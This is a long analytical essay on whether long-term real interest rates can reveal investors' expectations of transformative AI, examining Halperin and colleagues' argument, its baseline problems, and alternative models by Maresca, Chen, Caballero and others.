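They gave two examples of market prices that seemed to reflect information before it was public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices apparently pointed to the company responsible before investigators had published anything definitive. In 1954, after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that lithium producers' shares had risen by 461%, while those of companies that produced other candidate materials had hardly moved. He correctly concluded that the bombs used lithium, and his employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed his paper about it.

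These examples bear on the common worry that AI companies may keep their progress secret. The lithium price rose even though the government had told the public nothing about the material. But in both cases the event had already happened and some people knew the answer, so traders only had to find it out or guess it. By contrast, nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. The authors listed tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as work still to be done, so this part of the case is more a reasonable starting assumption than an established result.

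Market efficiency is also difficult to test on its own. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that a price can be judged wrong only against a theory of what it should be. If the two disagree, either the market or the theory could be wrong. This makes market efficiency hard to refute, but it also limits what low yields can show about AI. If transformative AI arrived in 2030 and yields stayed low until the last moment, investors might have been wrong about AI, or the theory might have been wrong about yields.

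Unequal gains could also weaken the link. If only a small group in Silicon Valley gets rich, everyone else still has a reason to save. Chow and colleagues gave two answers. First, wealthier people have more influence on prices, so if a minority expects to become enormously rich, its reluctance to save will have a large effect on the interest rate. Second, they doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. The second answer assumes that growth in output reaches people's incomes, and bond yields can't be used to test that assumption.

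Another worry is that nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can profit by betting against bonds only if other investors come to share that fear while there is still time to spend the money. If extinction came overnight, yields would never rise and the bet wouldn't pay. Chow and colleagues accepted the point but noted that such a scenario would require AI to take over very suddenly and investors to miss every warning beforehand.

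They also pointed out that a pessimist can act without waiting for yields to rise. If yields are too low given the chance of extinction, it makes sense to borrow now and spend the money, for instance on AI safety research. This works even if extinction comes without warning, since the borrower never has to repay. If enough people did it, their borrowing would push yields up. But most people cannot borrow much at anything like the government's rate, so this pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from professional bond investors.

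The 30-year US real yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022, the year before the post appeared. The authors considered whether investors had started to expect AI sooner, but thought that high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes. They were probably right, but if investors' expectations about AI did begin to change, the first rise in yields would also have other plausible explanations. This makes it somewhat easier to count low yields against short timelines than to count a rise in their favor.

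### Halperin's position since 2023

The November 2023 paper's conclusion was more modest than the post's. The post had said that markets decisively rejected short timelines. Chow and colleagues instead recommended monitoring real interest rates as a promising way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. This evidence could start to favour short timelines if yields rose far enough.

Readers continued to take the paper mainly as evidence for long timelines. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) summarised it as arguing that, if we believe the markets, artificial general intelligence "is not coming for some time". The post then objected that economic growth can take different forms, so a richer future might not reduce people's desire to save the way the simple theory predicts.

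Halperin, by then an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, discussed the thesis at length in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, published on September 1, 2025. He talked about why interest rates might rise if markets expected transformative AI, and about the gap between AI's strong benchmark results and its limited economic effects so far. That gap matters because bond investors care about future consumption. AI can get much better at benchmarks without making anyone richer, and yields need not respond until investors expect the improvement to reach the wider economy. The episode also covered how markets handle low-probability events and whether secrecy at AI companies keeps information out of prices.

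In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, Halperin was still trying to explain why interest rates did not yet reflect the growth that people in Silicon Valley expect. If they are right about growth, the original argument implies that bond investors either disagree with them or have not yet adjusted their expectations.

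Judging by Christensen and Rudebusch's August summary of the 2026 paper, its central claim about direction has not changed. But the June version also considers why real rates might not rise. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it allows that AI could make people less certain about their future consumption, which would lower real rates. Its appendix covers models in which rates stay flat or fall even though people expect AI to speed up growth. In some of these models, consumers are short-sighted and do not plan around their future wealth. If many people behave like that, they could believe in short timelines and still save as before, so low yields would not count against those timelines.

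## The view that yields cannot exclude low or moderate probabilities

On this view, yields are useful for detecting extreme beliefs about transformative AI but nearly useless for detecting milder ones. Even if every investor plans decades ahead, a small chance of transformative AI hardly changes a bond's yield. A 10% chance that a 30-year bond will be worthless at maturity lowers its price by 10% today, but spread over 30 years, that adds only about a third of a percentage point to its annual yield. Someone who sees a 30-year real yield of 1.6% therefore can't easily tell whether investors ignore AI or think it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

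### The size of the signal

The table gives the most each probability can add to a yield, which is its effect when m is 0. The last column is the effect on the 30-year yield divided by that yield's rise of two percentage points during 2022.

| Probability of transformative AI by maturity | Largest AI component, 10-year yield | Largest AI component, 30-year yield | 30-year effect as a share of the 2022 rise |
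|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points | 2% |
| 5% | 0.51 points | 0.17 points | 9% |
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points | 18% |
| 20% | 2.23 points | 0.74 points | 37% |
| 50% | 6.93 points | 2.31 points | 116% |

The rise during 2022 was almost six times as large as anything a 10% chance of extinction could produce.

The same probability adds three times as much to the ten-year yield, but that yield also moves more for other reasons. According to the January 2023 post by Chow and colleagues, the ten-year US real yield rose from below −1% in March 2022 to 1.6% by the end of the year. That rise of more than 2.6 points is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of extinction within ten years. The problem is worse for shorter bonds, because central banks have more influence on their yields.

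Yields have risen further since then. In March 2026, Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, which is 1.15 points higher than at the end of 2022. In the post's model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise yields by almost exactly that much, but Halperin thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation had probably caused the rise in rates since the pandemic.

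When the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast asked how anyone would know why rates had risen, Halperin said there was no definitive way to tell. He suggested checking whether other evidence fits, such as the share prices of the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC, or surveys of financial analysts. At the time, these two checks gave conflicting results, because the chip companies' shares had risen a great deal while the average ten-year growth forecast from banks and consultancies had barely changed.

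Researchers can detect much smaller movements if they average over many dates. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields at some maturities fell by an average of a little over 0.1 percentage points around the dates of 30 AI model releases. But this method only measures changes around known dates, so it can't show how much AI was already contributing to the yield before the first release.

Traders also have little reason to correct a mispricing when the probability is small. Suppose investors ignore AI and one trader correctly believes that it has a 10% chance of causing extinction within 30 years. She values a 30-year zero-coupon bond at 10% less than its price, so she shorts it. If the yield then falls by two points, reversing the rise of 2022, she loses more than 80% of the amount she shorted. Few people would take that risk for an expected gain of 10%, especially when they might have to wait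 decades for other investors to agree.

Halperin said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that there was good evidence that markets price distant events less accurately, because correcting a mistake ties up money for longer. His example was US presidential elections, where candidates with no chance of winning can keep implausibly high odds four years before the vote. The yield on a 30-year bond could therefore be off by a few tenths of a percentage point without anyone finding it worthwhile to correct the error.

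### What Halperin claims for the method

Halperin's claims are narrower than the common summary of the 2023 argument. In the Mercatus Center interview, he called the argument "a simple gut check". He thought growth of 30% a year, or even a little over 10%, would certainly push interest rates up a lot. But he said it would be hard to infer 5% growth from interest rates, even though 5% would be astounding compared with the present 2% or 3%. In his view, low rates rule out only the most extreme scenario on a short horizon.

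With γ at 1, yields rise by two or three points when expected growth increases from 2% or 3% to 5%. If a rise of that size is hard to recognise, as Halperin's remark about 5% growth suggests, then so is the effect of any probability of transformative AI that raises yields by that much or less. That includes probabilities of up to 18% to 26% within ten years, or 45% to 59% within thirty, even if AI would mean certain extinction. Halperin did not do this calculation, and he may have been speaking loosely. But anyone who accepts his remark can't also use yields to dismiss a 15% chance of transformative AI within a decade.

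In *Basil Halperin*, an episode of their podcast on the economics of AI, Benzell and Fradkin pressed Halperin to say how much a rise in yields would change his forecast. He said that another percentage point would leave him "pretty surprised and interested", but that he was not there to go from market prices back to probabilities. He described the argument as a sanity check, mostly on the very shortest timelines, partly because he doubts macroeconomic models can make precise predictions. He therefore prefers to rely only on the direction in which growth and mortality risk move interest rates.

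He put the chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030 at 10% to 15%, and the chance of something similar between 2035 and 2050 at 50% to 80%. If investors shared only his view of the years before 2030, the 30-year yield would rise by at most 0.35 to 0.54 points, which is too little to detect. If they also shared his view of the later period, the total probability by 2050 would be at least 60%, which could add about three points. The 30-year yield was then 2.6%, by his account, so the baseline would have to be slightly below zero. Yields are therefore some evidence that investors disagree with him about the 2040s, but almost no evidence that they disagree with him about the next few years. He also told the Future of Life Institute that he was substantially more bullish on transformative AI than markets are.

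Fradkin expected interest rates to be a late indicator, because the economy would show other signs before enough investors expected 30% growth. For instance, spending on data centres might reach 5% or 10% of GDP. Halperin replied that rates respond to expected growth, so they can rise before anyone builds the data centres. Halperin is right about the order of events in theory, but investors might raise their estimate of the chance of transformative AI within 30 years from 1% to 10% without visibly affecting the 30-year yield. Yields could therefore still be a late indicator of what investors believe.

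### The misfit between the model and the yield

All of this assumes that the observer knows the baseline yield. The model in the January 2023 post gave a 30-year yield of 2.8% without AI, but the actual yield was 1.6%. The model therefore valued a 30-year zero-coupon bond at 44 cents per dollar of face value, while the bond cost 62 cents. Any chance of transformative AI would lower the model's price further, so the best fit is a probability of zero, which still leaves a gap of 18 cents.

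The inversion formula gives a probability of −43% for these two yields, which only means that the baseline is too high. If investors gave AI no probability, the model overpredicted the yield by 1.2 points, which is more than the 1.1 points that a 20% chance by 2043 would add. If they believed in that 20% chance, it overpredicted by 2.3 points. Claiming that the market rejects the 20% forecast means treating an error of 1.2 points as believable and an error of 2.3 as unbelievable, and nothing in the model supports that distinction. Even an inaccurate model is enough to reject a 50% chance by 2027, because the error would then be 14.2 points.

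Chow and colleagues relied on differences instead of levels. They also said that simple models of this kind are known to overpredict interest rates, and that adding other factors, such as precautionary saving, would lower the predicted rates. They said the model's directional predictions help to explain the fall in real rates over the previous 30 years or so.

Precautionary saving, the paper's explanation for the misfit, is plausible only if people save mainly against their own misfortunes and can't insure themselves fully. Uncertainty about consumption growth lowers the yield by ½γ² times the variance of that growth. With γ at 1, lowering the yield by 1.2 points requires consumption growth to have a standard deviation of about 15% a year. Total consumption growth in a rich country normally has a standard deviation of only a couple of percentage points, which lowers the yield by about 0.02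 points. A single household can face swings of 15%, for example when someone loses a job or falls ill.

But AI could change how secure people feel about their own incomes. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that some people in San Francisco talk about saving more because they are unsure what AI will do to them. He said one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis is that AI might enrich a few people and leave many others worse off. A small change in security would hide a small probability. If the typical household swing in the calculation above rose from 15.5% to 17.6%, the yield would fall by 0.35 points, cancelling the whole effect of a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years. A fall of that size would hardly matter to someone looking for a rise of five or ten points.

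### A difference still needs a baseline

The paper's 3.1-point difference is between two outputs of the same model. It estimates how much the 30-year yield would rise if investors who had ignored AI adopted the Cotra forecast. To find out whether investors have already adopted that forecast, an observer needs the difference between the actual yield and what the yield would actually be if investors ignored AI. The model can't provide this because its baseline turned out to be wrong.

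An observer could use an earlier yield as the baseline instead. The 30-year yield was −0.4% at the start of 2022, which would make the AI component two points at the end of the year. The formula then gives a 45% chance of extinction within 30 years, up from zero a year earlier. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, and Chow and colleagues sensibly did not read the rise this way. But if the baseline can rise by about two points in a year, a comparison with past yields can't detect a belief that adds half a point.

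The baseline also drifts over longer periods. The post lists slower population growth, longer retirements and an ageing population as other likely influences on real rates, but argues that growth of 30% a year or more would probably outweigh them. That is reasonable if investors are nearly certain of explosive growth, but much less convincing if they give it a 10% chance, because an effect of 0.35 points is too small to outweigh the other influences.

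In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues claim that, to the extent that markets are efficient, the level of long-term real rates can be used to forecast transformative AI. This claim is hard to reconcile with the reply that only differences matter. A forecaster who uses the level has to know what rates would be without AI, and even one who uses only changes has to know how much that baseline has changed over the same period.

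### Consistency and exclusion

Low yields are consistent with a low probability of transformative AI if at least one reasonable baseline implies it, but they show that the probability is low only if every reasonable baseline implies it. People who discuss AI timelines often infer the second claim from the first without noticing.

The 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. A baseline of 1.5% implies a 3% chance of extinction within 30 years, a baseline of 1.1% implies 14%, and a baseline of 0.5% implies 28%. All three baselines are plausible, so the yield doesn't exclude any of these probabilities.

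The yields of 2022 also roughly indicate how low a baseline can go. Under the formula's assumptions, AI can only raise the yield, so the baseline is never higher than the yield. The 30-year baseline must have been −0.4% or lower at the start of 2022, and the ten-year baseline must have been below −1% in March. If the 30-year and ten-year baselines had been −0.4% and −1% at the end of the year, the observed yields would have implied a 45% chance of extinction within 30 years and a 23% chance within ten. If AI left m at 0.1 instead of killing everyone, the figures would be 50% and 25%.

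These limits are generous, because pandemic-era yields were unusually low and monetary policy had tightened a lot by December 2022. Still, they suggest that yields at the end of that year excluded a 50% chance within ten years but could not firmly exclude a 20% chance. Over 30 years, they excluded very little below 40%. The paper concludes that investors did not seem to consider transformative AI particularly likely over horizons of 30 to 50 years, but that conclusion is as consistent with investors assigning it a 40% probability as with their assigning it 4%.

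A bolder claim is that yields can't even distinguish a 1% chance from a 15% chance. The yields implied by these two probabilities differ by at most 0.51 percentage points on a 30-year bond and 1.52 points on a ten-year bond. Suppose an observer initially thinks investors are equally likely to hold either belief. Her estimate of the baseline equals the observed yield, and she knows that such estimates typically miss by 1.2 points, the size of the model's misfit. If the errors are normally distributed, the 30-year yield should move her from 50:50 to only 53:47 in favour of 1%. The ten-year yield, used to test the same two probabilities over ten years, should move her to 71:29.

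The claim is almost literally true for 30-year bonds but somewhat exaggerated for ten-year bonds. Odds of 71:29 are weak evidence, but a careful forecaster would still use them. If she were choosing between a 1% and a 50% probability of transformative AI within ten years, she could use the ten-year yield to decide with almost no doubt.

The slope of the yield curve can help in some cases. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he would want to look at maturities from one year to thirty, because each reflects expectations over a different period. A 10% chance of extinction that falls entirely within the next ten years adds 1.05 points to the ten-year yield and 0.35 to the 30-year yield, narrowing the gap between them by 0.7 points. At the time of the interview, the 30-year yield was 0.8 points higher than the ten-year yield. If markets had priced in that risk, the gap without it would have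 been 1.5 points, which is possible. An arrival rate that stays the same every year adds equally to both yields, so the slope can't detect it.

### Forecasters with a 10% and a 50% chance

A 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years is consistent with the ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022. If investors had believed in that chance, it would have accounted for at most 1.05 percentage points of the yield, leaving a baseline of about 0.55%. But the yield doesn't show that they did, because investors who believed in a 1% chance could have produced the same yield with a baseline of 1.5%. The yield therefore gives a forecaster whose estimate is 10% very little reason to raise or lower it. Evidence about the technology itself should count for much more.

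By contrast, a 50% chance of transformative AI arriving within five years would raise the ten-year yield by 6.9 points if AI meant extinction, even if it had no chance of arriving later. If AI instead meant growth of 30% a year, the rise would be about 5.4 points, with γ at 1 and an equal chance of arrival in each of the five years. The baseline yield at the end of 2022 would then have been between −5.3% and −3.8%, far below even the yields of March 2022.

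A forecaster with this view has to accept either that investors disagree with them or that investors' beliefs don't affect yields in the way the theory requires. Halperin gives investors' judgment real weight at this horizon, where he expects markets to be more efficient than over decades. He told the Future of Life Institute that he finds the market evidence most useful as a reason to worry less about short timelines.

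## The view that yields cannot be converted into AI probabilities at all

The inversion formula, e^(−ΔT) = 1 − p(1 − m), assumes that people act on their beliefs about AI, that an extra unit of consumption is worth less after transformative AI arrives, and that expecting AI does not affect the yield in any other way. If any of these assumptions is false, the formula can give the wrong probability even when the observer knows the baseline exactly. Critics have challenged all three, and some of their objections weaken the method far more than others.

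### Whether beliefs reach prices

A belief affects a price only if someone who holds it acts on it. Households that expect AI to kill them or make them rich can save less, and a trader with the same expectation can short long-term bonds and wait for other people to change their minds. However, the trader's bet ties up capital until money is no longer useful to the trader.

A contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives is worthless to its last owner if everyone will by then be dead, or so rich that $100 means nothing. Nobody should pay for it the day before arrival, so nobody should pay for it the day before that, and so on back to the present. A short position in bonds has the same problem if yields stay low until AI arrives. It benefits the trader only if other investors notice that AI is coming while the trader still has time to spend the profit.

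The objection also depends on m, because profits that arrive after AI are worthless only if m is close to 0. If people still value money highly after AI arrives, a trader has a good reason to bet on its arrival, but then the theory predicts only a small rise in yields. Traders therefore have the least incentive to correct a mispricing when the mispricing should be largest.

Saving decisions don't have this problem, because a household that saves less gets the benefit immediately. But most of the households making these decisions don't follow AI. If γ is 1 and everyone can trade freely, the p in the formula is the average of individual probabilities, weighted by each person's current spending. Rich people count for more, but a small group of believers still has little effect on the average. If people who account for 5% of spending see a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years and everyone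 else sees no chance, the average is 2.5% and the 30-year yield rises by 0.08 percentage points. If the believers account for a quarter of spending, the yield rises by 0.45 points.

Someone who has never thought about transformative AI enters this average as a zero. There may be many such people. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, uses forecasts by people who follow AI closely and warns that the average household's beliefs probably differ a great deal from them, since many households pay little attention to AI and expect economic conditions to continue as they are. The same may be true of bond traders, whose work mostly concerns inflation and central banks. They could also believe in transformative AI and prefer to buy shares in AI companies, which can pay off years before arrival. (If they sell bonds or borrow to pay for the shares, they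 push yields up anyway.)

The formula still gives the average belief of people who save, but that average is harder to treat as a forecast about AI. Most of the beliefs in it are zeros, which may reflect inattention instead of judgment. Andrews and Farboodi present evidence that yields move around AI model releases, which suggests that at least some bond investors are paying attention.

### New goods and relative standing

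The formula works only if growth makes an extra unit of consumption less valuable. A second car is worth less to most people than the first, but growth also brings things that nobody could buy before. A rich merchant in 1700 could not buy antibiotics. If AI keeps producing new goods that people want as much as the old ones, people might become far richer and still value the next unit almost as highly as they do now.

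Andrews and Farboodi list models by Scanlon (2019) and Trammell (2024), in which the variety of goods increases, among those where real yields can stay flat or fall as people come to expect faster growth. A simple calculation shows how strong the effect has to be. Suppose people divide their spending C equally among N goods, and the value of an extra unit depends only on how much of each good they already have, so that it equals (C ÷ N)^(−γ). If N grows as fast as C, this value never falls and m is 1. If N grows as C^θ, where θ (theta) is between 0 and 1, then

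m = R^(−γ(1 − θ))

where R is how many times richer AI has made people than they would otherwise have been. With θ at 0.5, for example, a hundredfold rise in spending brings a tenfold rise in the number of goods.

The table applies this to a 30-year bond with an AI component of one percentage point in its yield and γ = 1. In the last two columns, growth is 30% a year for 30 years starting today, compared with 2% otherwise, so R is about 1,450.

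| θ | m if R = 10 | Implied probability | m if R = 1,450 | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 29% | 0.001 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 38% | 0.03 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | none fits | 0.48 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | none fits | 1 | none fits |

New goods therefore have to offset almost all of the fall in marginal utility before they make much difference to a forecast of explosive growth. At θ = 0.9, they offset nine tenths of the effect of γ, but someone who becomes 1,450 times richer still values an extra unit of consumption only half as much as before. The objection is much more serious for growth that makes people ten times richer, because even certainty that AI will arrive might then raise the 30-year yield by only 0.77 percentage points.

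History gives some support to the standard view. In a comment on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one reader argued that new goods have significantly slowed the fall in marginal utility as people get richer, but have not stopped it. The reader expected the same of an AI boom and concluded that low rates remain evidence that most investors don't anticipate one soon, even though nobody can infer exact beliefs from them. Chow and colleagues found higher real rates in international data where people expected faster growth. This also supports the standard view, because growth in those decades brought plenty of new goods too. Still, no historical period is a good guide to the goods that would come with growth of 30% a year. Another commenter suggested that AI might lengthen people's lives, which could make extra wealth more valuable because they would have more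 years to pay for. A third replied that this depends on how much the additional years would cost.

If people care about relative standing, whether money keeps its value after an AI boom depends on how they compare themselves with their neighbours. Suppose they care only about the gap between their own consumption and their neighbours', in units of goods. A boom that makes everyone equally rich then leaves the value of an extra unit unchanged, so m is 1. But if they care about the ratio, an extra unit buys only a tenth as much standing once everyone is ten times richer, so m is 0.1 whatever the value of γ. Andrews and Farboodi accordingly say that only certain models of this kind break the link between growth and yields.

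If m is 1 after growth, yields contain no information about the probability of an AI boom, because investors would pay the same for a bond whether or not they expected one. Yields still contain information about extinction, because new goods can't make a bond's payoff valuable to investors who have died. In that case, p(1 − m) is the probability of extinction. A one-point component on a 30-year bond would imply a 26% chance of extinction, while the chance of explosive growth could be anything from 0% to 74%.

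### Losses for the people who hold safe bonds

Transformative AI could also make an extra unit of consumption more valuable to bondholders, if they end up poorer while the economy booms. Chen models this possibility in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), where a representative household receives a share of total consumption and the owners of AI receive the rest. The household can buy shares in listed AI companies, but some AI equity is not available to it, so it cannot fully insure against losing its share of consumption. If the economy becomes ten times larger but the household's share of consumption falls from 70% to 3.5%, its consumption halves.

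With γ at 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them, so m is 4. A small probability of this outcome can cancel a much larger probability of extinction. Suppose investors believe that by the time a bond matures there is

- an 80% chance that nothing unusual happens,
- a 15% chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, where m is 0,
- a 5% chance that AI halves bondholders' consumption, where m is 4.

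The bond's price relative to its price without any AI risk is then

0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 4 = 1

so the yield does not move at all. Investors see a 20% chance that AI will transform their lives, yet the AI component is zero at whatever maturity these probabilities apply to. The average m across the AI futures is exactly 1, and the inversion formula divides zero by zero. Without the 5% chance of losses, the same 15% chance of extinction would have raised the 30-year yield by 0.54 points or the ten-year yield by 1.63. If the chance of losses were 10% instead of 5%, the 30-year yield would fall by 0.47 points.

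The offsetting probability depends heavily on γ and on how much people lose. It equals the probability of extinction or abundance divided by m − 1. To offset the same 15%, investors would have to assign a 15% chance to halved consumption if γ is 1, but only about a 2% chance if γ is 3. If γ is 2 and people lose a fifth of their consumption, the required chance is 27%. So the objection is strong only if investors fear severe losses or are very averse to low consumption.

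Fear of loss can also grow along with hope and with fear of extinction. Chen's model follows the economist Charles Jones in assuming that extinction is most likely in futures where AI is powerful enough to produce enormous growth. If AI that powerful would also displace workers and small investors, good news about AI capabilities would make both high and low values of m more likely. Yields could then barely change even if investors' beliefs changed completely.

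The usual reply, that the rich have more influence on prices and would be the ones to gain, works only if the same people set the prices of shares and safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier research in which different groups set them, because stock market participation varies widely. Inequality can also make wealthy shareholders want more bonds. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*, which is about the past fall in real interest rates rather than AI, models an economy where a shrinking group of people owns most of the capital. As inequality rises, these owners' consumption becomes more volatile, so they buy bonds as a precaution, as do workers with less stable wages. The extra saving by both groups lowers real rates.

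### Maresca's two models

In Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the earlier counterexample, the safe rate falls while growth accelerates to 11% a year. The paper assumes that AI can automate most human labor. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the rate falls because AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who price the safe bond don't share in those gains, or see their labor lose value, so their consumption can fall while total consumption rises. Maresca writes that people who live on their wages and have no access to risky capital markets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", as quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*.

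Growth raises the return on capital in this economy, but the increase appears in the return on shares. The equity premium, the extra return that investors demand on shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields on safe bonds fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. The result shows that very fast growth need not raise safe yields. But growth of 11% a year is well below the usual threshold for transformative AI, so the result alone doesn't settle what growth of 30% would do.

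Maresca's 2025 model makes the opposite prediction from a similar fear of losing wages. All households start out identical, and all of them can own capital. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces all human labor. The income that people used to earn from work then goes to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share of it is proportional to

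(its capital ÷ average capital)^λ

on the day AI arrives. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and the model is equivalent to the one by Chow and colleagues without extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor.

Capital is therefore worth more than its ordinary return, because it also buys a claim on future wages. The value of this claim rises with the probability that AI arrives soon, with λ and with the future wages at stake. Bonds do not count towards a household's share of these wages, so households want compensation for lending instead of buying capital. The interest rate must therefore rise until households no longer want to borrow without limit to buy capital. All households save more, but since they are identical, none increases its share.

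Maresca runs the model with two sets of timelines, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the other on Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose users put more probability on AI arriving in the near future. In both sets, AI arrives once a series of technical breakthroughs is complete, and the number of breakthroughs and their difficulty are uncertain. Each probability curve stops after 60 years, and any remaining probability counts as AI never arriving. The yield without AI is 2.8%, as in the January 2023 post by Chow and colleagues. The last column of the table below gives the result of applying the inversion formula to Maresca's 30-year rates, with m set to 0.

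| Timeline | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate | Probability within 30 years from the inversion formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 71% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 93% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 95% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% | 56% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% | 93% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% | 97% |

Households hold the same beliefs in all three rows for the Metaculus timeline, but the formula returns probabilities from 56% to 97%. The error comes from the baseline. Competition makes households cut their consumption today, so they would be consuming much more in 30 years even if AI never arrived. That raises the yield in every future, including those without AI, and the formula converts the increase into a higher p.

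The size of these effects is hard to take literally. Households in the model initially save about 80% of output. Maresca concedes that this is extreme and attributes it partly to leaving out borrowing limits and differences in belief. In the version without competition, household saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years.

The direction of the result also depends on Maresca's assumption that bonds don't count as wealth when AI arrives. If they counted as much as capital, a lender would lose nothing in the race, and competition would no longer push the interest rate above the return on capital, which falls over time in the model because households accumulate so much capital. A government bond is part of its owner's wealth, and the owner could sell it to buy shares in an AI company. But the proceeds might buy very few shares once everyone can see that AI is arriving, so the assumption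 is not absurd.

In both papers, people who fear losing their wages save more, but the papers differ in what those people can buy. In the 2025 model, everyone can buy capital that gives them a claim on AI income, so safe bonds have to offer a high yield to compete. In the 2026 model, many people can buy only safe assets, and their demand lowers the yield. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If so, someone who knew that investors expected transformative AI would also need to know who can own the AI to predict whether the yield would be high or low.

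### Saving by the newly rich

Yields can also fall if AI enriches people who save most of what they gain. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, AI capital takes over workers' tasks, so a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, who save more of their income than workers do. The extra saving lowers the return investors require. Lower required returns support high share prices, which fund more investment, and that investment shifts still more income to the owners. The cycle lasts only as long as investors remain collectively optimistic.

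Unlike Maresca's 2026 model, this account does not require anyone to expect to be poorer. Andrews and Farboodi point out that it is compatible with rising consumption for most people. In a later version of the paper, Caballero finds that workers' wages are higher once the economy reaches its high-capital state.

In that version, optimism first raises the real interest rate, because the owners of capital have to postpone consumption to pay for the new investment. The rate is lower only after the economy has built up enough capital. Investors who expected this sequence could demand higher yields on short bonds and accept lower ones for later periods, so applying the formula at several maturities could give contradictory answers.

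Building data centres can have a similar effect on rates even if nobody expects transformative AI. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, that surging investment in data centres is pushing rates up, but that lower investment in housing offsets this for now. Andrews and Farboodi mention that uncertainty about AI could also lower rates, because firms may delay investments they cannot easily undo and so demand less funding. None of these effects requires a change in the probability of explosive growth or extinction.

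The error in the inversion is easy to calculate if someone can estimate how much extra saving lowers yields. Each tenth of a percentage point that this saving takes off the 30-year yield offsets the effect of a probability of extinction of up to 3%. If saving by the newly rich lowers that yield by half a point, it fully offsets the effect of a 14% chance. Caballero's mechanism could therefore hide a moderate probability, but it would have to lower the ten-year yield by an enormous amount, almost seven points, to hide a 50% chance of extinction within ten years.

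### Safer public debt

AI could also lower yields by making governments more likely to repay their debts in full. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from the idea that government debt is ultimately backed by future tax revenue minus future non-interest spending. Faster growth raises revenue much more than spending, partly because costs such as Medicare's depend mainly on how many people turn 65. According to the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth were a tenth of a percentage point slower each year for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

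They estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of its market value. This assumes, as the standard argument does, that real rates rise with growth. If rates did not change, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. Consumption smoothing therefore still reduces the value of the debt, but the improvement in public finances outweighs it.

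The effect on yields is less certain. For the same extra 0.1 percentage points of growth, the post gives a fall in nominal yields of about 0.7 points in one passage and 1.01 in another. If the effect scaled proportionally, even the smaller figure would mean a fall of about 3.5 points for half a point of extra growth, which is hard to believe. Of the 1.01 points, 0.39 would come from lower expected inflation, which has no direct effect on real yields. The rest would come from a lower term premium and from what investors pay for the safety and convenience of Treasuries.

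Investors might also doubt that the government would keep the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Andrews and Farboodi tested for a change in default risk and found that the cost of insuring US government debt for five years mostly stayed at its usual level around AI model releases. This counts against the mechanism, though the evidence covers only one maturity.

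Safer debt matters least for the kind of AI that the inversion is meant to detect. Suppose investors expect the government to deliver only 80% of what it owes on a 30-year bond if transformative AI does not arrive, but all of it if AI does. The bond is then worth m ÷ 0.8 in the AI futures, relative to its value in the others. With p at 20% and m at 0.1, this reduces the AI component only from 0.66 to 0.64 points, because the government's finances improve in futures where repayment is worth little to the bondholder, or nothing after extinction. The difficulty comes from futures where AI adds to ordinary growth without transforming the economy. Investors who raise their estimate of transformative AI may also expect AI to add a few tenths of a point to growth in those futures, where safer debt has its full effect on the yield and so lowers the baseline.

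### The probabilities that still fit a yield

These objections leave very different ranges of probabilities. The table compares a one-point AI component on a 30-year bond with a component of zero. The half-point effects in the last two rows are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumption | Probabilities that fit one point | Probabilities that fit zero |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI means extinction and has no other effect on the yield | 26% | 0% |
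| New goods keep m at 1 after explosive growth | 26% for extinction, up to 74% for growth | 0% for extinction, anything for growth |
| AI may leave bondholders poorer | 26% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Extra saving or safer debt lowers the yield by half a point, and AI means extinction | 36% | 14% |
| Competition for wealth raises the yield by half a point, and AI means extinction | 14% | none |

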